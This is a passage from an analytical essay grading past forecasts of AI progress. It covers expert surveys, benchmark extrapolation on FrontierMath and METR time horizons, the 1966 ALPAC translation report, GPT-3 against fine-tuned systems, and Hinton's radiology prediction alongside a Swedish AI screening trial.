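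Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the researchers did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than forecast and none later. ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey, reached five milestones that the researchers had forecast to be four to ten years away. They also forecast that AI would win at the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI had beaten top players in 2019.

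Alexander suspects that many respondents were not basing their forecasts on any measure. If "about six years" feels right for a medium-hard task, a researcher will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI then manages the task in 2023, the 2016 answer will look much better than the 2022 answer, although both came from the same habit. Over the six years between the two surveys, the median forecast moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and always predicting the same number of years ahead. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. In 2016 researchers gave 2061 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation.

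Forecasts for maths drifted in the same way. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years, or about 2050, as reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the group's December 2024 survey, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median was about 2054. The second forecast was about four years later than the first, though the two surveys reached different people and the difference may be partly chance.

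OpenAI's system solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. In November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The researchers' median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late for an event that was less than two years away when they made it.

That is the biggest miss in the scored record, and it fits a wrong-rate error best, because solving a famous unsolved problem is a fair test of mathematical ability and clearly matters. But the survey gives the respondents' dates and not their reasons, so we can't rule out that they simply picked a date that sounded far enough away for a very hard problem.

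### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the regular surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. In the round reported in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between August and September 2025. One question was about the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

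The median expert said 60 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter saying 81 percent or more and a quarter saying 30 percent or less. A common penalty for such forecasts, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens. The penalty was therefore 0.04 for a forecast of 81 percent, 0.16 for 60 percent, and 0.49 for 30 percent. The median expert did better than someone who always answers 50 percent, whose penalty would be 0.25, but still saw a 40 percent chance that the event would take more than fourteen years, when it took one.

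Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with results in October 2026. In Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts somewhat better. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most on the two benchmarks at the top of this table:

| Question | Forecast | Result | Likely error |
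|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Wrong-rate |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | Wrong-rate |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | 3 hours in April 2026 | Wrong-rate |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% | Adoption |
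| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Adoption |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60 percent on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2030. If Todd's 53 percent refers to the same part, models were already most of the way to 60 percent four years before then.

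As of October 2026, Todd's list is biased toward forecasts that were too low, because a year-end forecast is proven too low as soon as the score passes it but can't be proven too high until the year is over. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The gaps on the two benchmarks are too large for this bias to explain, but it probably makes the panel as a whole look more pessimistic than it was.

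Some of the panel's questions will never have a result in this sense. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario of AI progress, then reported the answers as probabilities. The institute corrected its wording. We can learn little about what forecasters expect AI to do from their predictions of other people's opinions.

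### FrontierMath, worked through

Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. One was to expect progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow back towards its earlier pace. The other was to treat every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal gain. Todd now thinks a jump from 2 percent to 4 is as big as one from 10 to 20.

Doubling cannot go on for ever, because a score of 60 percent can't double. Working with odds avoids the problem. The odds are the share of problems a model solves divided by the share it fails:

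odds = score ÷ (1 − score).

A model that solves 60 percent of problems has odds of 1.5. If the odds double to 3, its score rises to 75 percent, but however many times they double, the score never reaches 100. If the odds grow by a constant factor in each period, the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, reports that the best score was 2.0 percent when a public forecasting survey opened at the end of November 2024 and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. Todd gives 40 percent for the later date, so the two sources probably refer to the same set of problems. Todd then gives 94 percent for September 2026 but doesn't name the version of the benchmark, so part of that last rise could come from a change in the problems.

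A forecaster at the end of 2025 who knew only the two earlier scores, 13 months apart, could have extrapolated to the score nine months later in two ways. The score had risen 38.7 points, or about 3 a month, so a straight line would add another 27 points and reach 67 percent. The odds had risen 34-fold, from 0.020 to 0.686. Nine more months at that rate would multiply them by 34 to the power 9/13, or about 11, giving odds of about 7.8 and a score of 89 percent.

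The odds came much closer to 94. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24 percent. A forecaster who started from that score would have got the following:

| Starting score | Straight line, September 2026 | Odds, September 2026 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, November 2024 | 67% | 89% | 94% |
| 24%, December 2024 | 53% | 55% | 94% |

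Starting from 24 percent, both methods give forecasts about 40 points too low. Choosing the right curve helped only forecasters who had also chosen the right starting point, and in December 2025 there was no clear evidence that the jump to 24 percent was part of the trend rather than a one-off. Progress also sped up in 2026, whichever starting point is used. The odds rose about 31 percent a month from the 2.0 percent score to the end of 2025, and about 42 percent a month after that.

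Assuming that progress follows an S-shaped curve can also make forecasts too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, o3 had scored 71.7 percent by the end of 2024. Epoch AI found that some forecasters reasoned that scores approach the maximum quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88 percent, but the actual best was 80.9 percent.

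### Forecasts that were close or too fast

The survey that asked about SWE-bench is the best counterexample to the idea that everyone underestimates AI. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI then compared the answers with what happened:

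| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
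| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

AI Digest's forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly. Months later, Todd forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than they had predicted for the end of 2025. The difference may come partly from who answered. AI Digest recruited people through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Such a group is more likely to expect a steep trend, and the trend in 2025 was steep.

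These forecasters predicted benchmark progress fairly well but underestimated revenue by nearly half. The revenue error came from misjudging the speed of adoption, although a wrong-measure error would leave the same pattern. Most participants who gave reasons did not work out revenue from benchmark scores, and many assumed that the companies' revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. Epoch AI recalculated with a more up-to-date starting figure of $6.4 billion, and tripling would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

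The Cybench forecasts missed partly because some forecasters thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these would attract scrutiny. None of the four errors covers a mistake about what companies will choose to report.

Forecasts that ran ahead of events usually got the speed wrong too. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that speed, the progress expected in the nine months to the end of 2025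 would take about fourteen months.

The 65 percent figure comes from averaging within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Results also varied widely across predictions. The scenario predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85 percent by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, which was about four months too early. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75 percent in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent in August.

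The August update also bears on whether a better measure would have helped. Lifland and colleagues had been forecasting from the time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, but had come to distrust it because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to do before it can replace a company's programmers. They therefore added two other measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn, and all three gave similar dates.

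Less than three months later, they changed their minds about the speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which puts it five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. METR's figure is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the figure is roughly right, three different measures had each led these forecasters to misjudge the rate of progress.

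Todd found that AI company leaders have also forecast progress slightly too early, and that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, reports a worse record. By September 2026 it had scored five well-known predictions and counted four as missed, including one that radiologists would soon be obsolete and another that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its score shows little about forecasters in general. It also counts a forecast that came true a year late as a miss, so it is a poor guide to whether the forecaster understood the technology.

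### Where the measure itself misled

The clearest case of a misleading measure is from 2012, when the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reports that Hanson's extrapolation from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. For example, if a subfield had covered 10 percent of the distance in those twenty years, it would need another 180 years at the same pace.

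This method uses the old measure because it judges AI by its progress toward human ability. Nobody can formally score a forecast that runs into the next century, but it already looks very poor when AI systems outdo professional mathematicians at solving open problems. One fault is that the method assumes progress is steady. AI models solved 2 percent of FrontierMath in late 2024 and 40 percent 13 months later. The other fault is that it measures progress separately in each subfield. An expert in machine translation could accurately report the progress of translation methods and have no reason to mention that one general system might soon do the work of many subfields.

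A better measure, computing power, was already available. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, and he used the steady improvement in computer chips to predict human-level AI in 2029. Neither his date nor Hanson's has arrived, but Kurzweil's looks far closer to correct. Hanson's measure failed because it relied on how much progress experts felt they had made, not because it compared AI with people, which Kurzweil also did.

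Another possible example is an AI Digest survey question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models in biology, chemistry and related fields from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 30 percent chance, and it happened. Many had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving enough help to people with only basic training. Some forecasters thus seem to have asked whether AI could match an expert at the expert's hardest task, although the definition included an easier and more relevant standard. They also underestimated how much help models could give, so this was partly a wrong-rate error.

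In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to do all but four of 39 tasks within ten years. The two longest waits were both for maths, 22 years for proving theorems worth publishing in a top journal and 27 for solving a Millennium-type problem. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house sooner, in 17 years. People find famous theorems harder than wiring, and the researchers may have ranked the tasks by this incumbent measure, human difficulty, and so put them in the wrong order.

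### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, offers a rival explanation for such misses: forecasters look at what AI can do now and how fast it is changing, and assume that future AI will be a better version of the same thing. On this account, they compare future AI with recent AI rather than with a human worker.

Economists have repeatedly judged AI by what current systems could do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could perform only tasks for which a programmer could write suitable rules, just as systems that learn from examples were starting to make that untrue. Later, when the best systems were good at sorting images and predicting outcomes, a popular book described AI as a source of cheap prediction. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't include question answering,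 image generation, programming or maths, the abilities that stood out in 2025. Most of these forecasts missed later uses of AI because people reasoned from the systems they knew well.

Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. In his calculation, language models could affect tasks that make up about 20 percent of work, measured by wages, and automating 23 percent of that would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6 percent. On those tasks, AI saves about 30 percent of labour costs, and labour is about half of the total cost, so the work becomes 15 percent cheaper. That is a productivity gain of about 17.6 percent on 4.6 percent of the economy, or 0.8 percent overall.

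The arithmetic is sound, but it holds the list of tasks fixed. If better systems could affect 60 percent of work and nothing else changed, the forecast would be three times as large. Nobody can score it until the 2030s, so for now Erdil's criticism is an argument about method. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he also correctly predicted no large effect on output by 2026.

The surveys suggest that Erdil's explanation and the idea that researchers ranked tasks by human difficulty are probably both partly right. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to beat the best players of StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020, but not to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university maths contest, until 2051. Beating the world's best StarCraft players is very hard for a person, so human difficulty doesn't explain why they expected it so soon, but AI's recent run of famous successes at games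 does. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2022, though robots were bad at it in 2016, and human difficulty explains that forecast better. Planned Obsolescence notes that progress was slower than the 2016 researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language.

On benchmarks, however, forecasters often erred by extrapolating too little. Many people whose Cybench forecasts were too low cited how hard the benchmark looked and did not use its past scores. Todd's forecasts were too low because they gave the recent trend only half weight. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) attributes good records on AI's technical progress largely to taking steep trends seriously. Nardo's example is an earlier scenario in which Daniel Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves and then act as agents, but was much less accurate about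 politics and culture.

Erdil partly agrees, arguing that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but that it fails for tasks AI cannot do at all. AI could do almost no research mathematics in December 2024, when researchers forecast that it was thirty years from solving a Millennium problem.

For such tasks Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that the ability is possible. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person of thirty has lived about 10^9 seconds, so about 10^24 operations should be enough to train a system if someone knows the right method. AI companies passed that amount around 2023, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil puts the computing needed to find one between what people have already used, at most 10^30 operations, and a ceiling of 10^45, based on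 how much evolution could have used. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the fifteen, giving a 20 percent chance of finding the method by then. Erdil halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be higher because companies can make up for a worse method with more computing.

An estimate of 10 percent or somewhat more is well above the 1 percent chance that superforecasters gave in 2022 to a prominent philosopher declaring by 2030 that human-level AI exists. But the estimate depends almost entirely on the ceiling and on treating each power of ten alike, and neither has a track record to check. Erdil has also argued publicly that transformative AI is still decades away, so a forecaster can refuse to be guided by today's systems and still expect a long wait.

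## Cases from AI: machine translation, language models and radiology

Scored forecasts show little about how people choose their own measures, so this section looks at three judgements that show more. In 1966 a committee compared machine translation with human translators. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton compared image-reading software with radiologists, and a few years later researchers compared general language models with specialised ones.

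### Machine translation in 1966

In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating simple Russian sentences into English. Ten years later, the American agencies funding further work wanted advice on whether to continue, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). According to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), researchers had hoped to produce English "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". The committee therefore compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost.

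One member, John Carroll, had 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rate the clarity of sentences from three human and three machine translations of the same book, on a scale from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). The human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A rating of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. One system's translation of an article on space biology rendered "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". In separate tests, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

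The machine was not even quick. The US Air Force's system took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while an outside contractor would have taken about 75 days over one of typical length. Most of the delay came from correcting the output, adding figures and equations, and waiting in queues between steps. The costs were as follows:

| Way of translating Russian | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | ALPAC's view of the quality |
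|---|---|---|
| Air Force's own translators | $40 | Good |
| Machine, with people correcting the output | $36 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service, which used part-time specialists | $21.60 | Fair |
| Machine, uncorrected | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

Uncorrected machine translation was by far the cheapest to produce, but it cost its readers time. ALPAC assumed that a reader's time was worth $10 an hour, and that 1,000 words took 0.08 hours to read in a human translation and 0.16 hours in a machine one. With *N* readers, the saving from using the machine instead of the part-time specialists was

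saving = $21.60 − $7.63 − $10 × *N* × (0.16 − 0.08) = $13.97 − $0.80*N*.

The machine was therefore cheaper for up to 17 readers. ALPAC thought this hardly mattered, because one agency made 175 copies of about 90 percent of its translations, and with 175 readers the saving becomes a loss of $126. But not everyone who receives a copy reads it, and ALPAC itself wanted a study of how many translations nobody ever read. With 12 actual readers, the machine is cheaper by ALPAC's formula. The formula leaves out the cost of misunderstandings, though, which would count against the machine.

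ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), a history of the report, states that it ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. Hutchins adds that people can exaggerate its effect, since Georgetown had received no money after 1963 and the University of Texas continued until 1975. The government's spending was probably nearer $12 million or $13 million than the $20 million ALPAC gave. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still at work and thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation* that research revived in the 1980s.

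### Text that nobody would pay to translate

ALPAC called it wasteful to translate anything without a definite reader, and futile to guess what someone might want one day. That made sense when translations had to be made before anyone asked for them. Today a web browser translates a foreign page when somebody opens it, for one reader who would never have hired a translator. ALPAC's own formula favors machine translation most when there is only one reader. That reader's alternative is usually no translation, rather than a better one at $21.60.

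A few people were already using rough translations this way. Hutchins (2014) writes that the systems at the Air Force, the US Atomic Energy authority and the European agency Euratom produced disappointing text that still met many recipients' need for quick information. But ALPAC knew of two attempts to give analysts uncorrected machine translations and judged both unsatisfactory, so the evidence was mixed.

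ALPAC used the incumbent measure. Its forecast was right about the next decade but not about later ones, and Hutchins agrees that the quality did not justify the money. But its standard for "useful" was too high, because people found rough translations useful long before anyone could mistake them for an American scientist's prose. A better measure would have been how much a rough translation helped someone who would otherwise have no translation.

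Even so, the number of such readers would have been hard to foresee. More than half of the $7.63 went on typing the Russian text into the computer. Translation on demand needed a complement, text already in digital form, which the web did not supply in quantity until the 1990s. I would call this mainly a missed-use error, and an understandable one.

ALPAC was more accurate about tools for translators, which it thought had much better prospects than fully automatic translation. In a test by the West German armed forces, translators with a computer-made glossary of technical terms made a third fewer errors than those without one, who took 66 percent longer on average. Translators did come to rely on such tools. In 2026, fully automatic translation is good enough that many translators also earn money by correcting its drafts. The huge amount of free machine translation is a poor guide to how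 much paid work they have lost, because much of that text would never have gone to a translator.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. In the late 2010s, researchers usually adapted one to a particular task by *fine-tuning* it, training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. With GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI tried putting the task in the *prompt*, the text that the model continues. GPT-3's prompt typically held 10 to 100 solved examples, and nobody retrained the model between tasks.

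The available tests were developed for specialised systems, and GPT-2 did badly on them. It correctly answered 4 percent of the factual questions in Natural Questions. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55, more than 35 points behind the best system by 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared GPT-3 with the best specialised systems. The tests use different scales, but a higher score is always better.

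| Test | GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, eight language-understanding tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE, high-school English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP, reading that requires arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| CoQA | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Translation from English to French | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 71.2 | 68.0 |

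GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the SuperGLUE tasks, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, a specialised system was usually the better choice for anyone who needed software for just one of these jobs.

But the right-hand column describes a collection of systems, while GPT-3 is a single model. Researchers had fine-tuned an earlier model, BERT-Large, on about 125,000 examples to do the SuperGLUE tasks. GPT-3 beat its average score with fewer than eight examples per task, or under 64 in all. So a better measure was available in 2020, the amount of labelled data a system needs to do a new task reasonably well. This measure matters most for jobs too small or too odd for anyone to collect data on, such as critiquing a short story, an example from Brown and colleagues. GPT-3 had no specialised system to compete with on these jobs, just as machine translation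 had no human translator to compete with on web pages that nobody would pay to translate.

Users of ChatGPT and later assistants also type what they want and do not have to train anything. That convenience is a large part of why so many people could use them. Other reasons are that the later models were much more capable and that their developers had trained them to follow instructions.

### Who saw the point in 2020

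Brown and colleagues wrote that people can switch between tasks after a brief instruction, and that language systems would need the same flexibility to be broadly useful. They tested the idea by training eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size. They were describing their own product, but they acknowledged how far earlier results from prompting had fallen behind fine-tuning.

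Other researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the scores. Brown and colleagues quote a 2020 argument that making models and data much larger was "not the path forward", partly because doubling a model's size had recently added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3, about ten times the size of the previous largest model of its kind, added 8 points without examples and 18 with them. The sceptics used a reasonable test but misjudged the rate of improvement. They also could not have known how much the form of the question mattered. Fill-in-the-blank examples, which showed GPT-3 that the answer was a single word, accounted for 10 of the 18 points.

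A reply that September, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), argued that small models could also learn from a few examples. It compared GPT-3 on SuperGLUE with PET, a method that rewrites a task as filling in a blank, using 32 labelled examples per task. This was a fair challenge to the expense of GPT-3. But PET trains the model separately for each task, and the researchers also prepared up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task. GPT-3 needed neither, an advantage that a SuperGLUE average doesn't measure.

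Researchers thus used the old measure when a better one was available. But it is harder to find anyone who used the gaps in these scores to predict that general models would not matter. The sceptics Brown and colleagues quote misjudged the rate of progress, so this case is only weak evidence that the old tests misled forecasters.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, in which a program with many layers of simple units learns from examples. At a 2016 conference, he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Data Skeptic quotes him as saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, though he said it might take ten. Gans, the economist who argued that most disruptive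 technologies fail, was there. He found the argument compelling and recalls that nobody on stage objected.

The scores soon seemed to support Hinton. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025. Mousa puts average pay that year at $520,000, about 48 percent more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts it at $571,000. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won’t replace human workers* reports that there were also more radiology jobs than five years earlier. The radiologists CNN interviewed gave an ageing population and greater use of scans as likely reasons.

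Gans, drawing on Mousa's research, points out that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teach, and check that the right scan was ordered. Most diagnostic programs answer one question about one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. American regulators require new approval when a company retrains a program, and insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a single fault could affect many patients.

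If software took over all the diagnosis, and the other two-thirds of a radiologist's work grew in step with the number of scans, each scan would need two-thirds as much of a radiologist's time as before. A 50 percent increase in scans would then keep the same number of radiologists busy.

Hinton has since explained his error. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview from June, he says he failed to allow for how many more scans people would have once reading them became cheaper. He had also pictured radiologists as like a former student, who took the job because he could read scans all day and never talk to anyone.

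If reading accounts for $40 of a $100 scan and software halves the reading time, the scan costs $80, but the number of scans must double to give radiologists as much reading work as before. A 20% price cut would rarely double the number of scans, so cheaper reading probably explains less of the demand for radiologists than the rest of their job and the needs of older patients do. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually and thinks his prediction was mainly too early.

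Hinton judged the software by a radiologist's skill at reading images. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, though software did overtake them on some narrow tasks. A better measure was the share of the job that consists of reading images, which he could have found out by asking radiologists. Gans and his co-authors looked into this for their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that people would keep, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists would thrive, which was closer to the truth than Hinton's certainty.

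### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening is closer to Hinton's view of radiology, because the main task is reading a very large number of similar images. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. The software selected one or two radiologists to read each image and marked suspicious areas for them.

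The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years after the last one. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers that screening caught, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

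| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The difference in interval cancers may be due to chance, since the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had set out to show that it was no more than 20 percent higher, and the result narrowly met that standard.

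Roughly two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared after more than two years, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers treated, so we don't yet know how much the extra detection benefits women.

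The radiologists' own measures were the right ones for this job, because the software took over part of a well-defined task and later diagnoses made it possible to check how many cancers it had missed. The trial also measured how radiologists performed with the software, which a test of the software alone would not have shown. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with it scored 76 percent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92, but a forecast based on that score that the doctors would improve greatly would have been wrong.

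### Why the misses went in opposite directions

ALPAC and Hinton both predicted a technology's overall effects from its performance on a professional's task. ALPAC expected hardly anyone to use machine translation because the systems scored badly. Hinton thought hospitals would stop needing radiologists, since he expected image-reading software to score well.

ALPAC and Hinton also treated the amount of work as fixed. ALPAC estimated that Americans spent about $22 million a year on translation, found more translators than jobs, and saw no need for a machine. Hinton, by his own account, did not allow for an increase in scans. If they had asked whether people would want more of the service at lower prices, ALPAC would have expected more from machine translation and Hinton would have expected more work for radiologists, though they still would not have known how much more, or when.

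According to Klenske, Tufekci would ask whether a machine is good enough to use at scale. That question would have helped ALPAC, because a rough translation was good enough for many readers. It would have helped Hinton only if he had also asked which part of a radiologist's job the machine was good enough to do.

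## Tests that compare AI with human work

ALPAC and Hinton had to estimate how a machine's skill at a professional's task would affect the people doing it. Several newer tests also compare machines with people, but more carefully. Researchers collect tasks from people's jobs, give them to AI systems, and compare the results with the time a person takes or the work a person produces.

### How METR measures a time horizon

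METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. A harder one, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30. A computer can score every task.

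METR measured how long the tasks take by hiring skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timing more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the length is four hours. For tasks without usable times, researchers estimated the length. Each AI system then tries each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

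METR then fits a curve to each system's results. Using odds, as in the FrontierMath calculation, the curve is

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*,

where *t* is the length of the task and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, so *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time. This is the 50 percent time horizon. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4, so the 80 percent time horizon is *h* ÷ 4^(1/*β*).

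Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. With *β* at 0.6, which is roughly right for that model, the curve gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The same model therefore has a time horizon of 12 hours or little more than one, depending on the success rate a user needs. Neither number measures how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

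The 50 percent success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Long tasks

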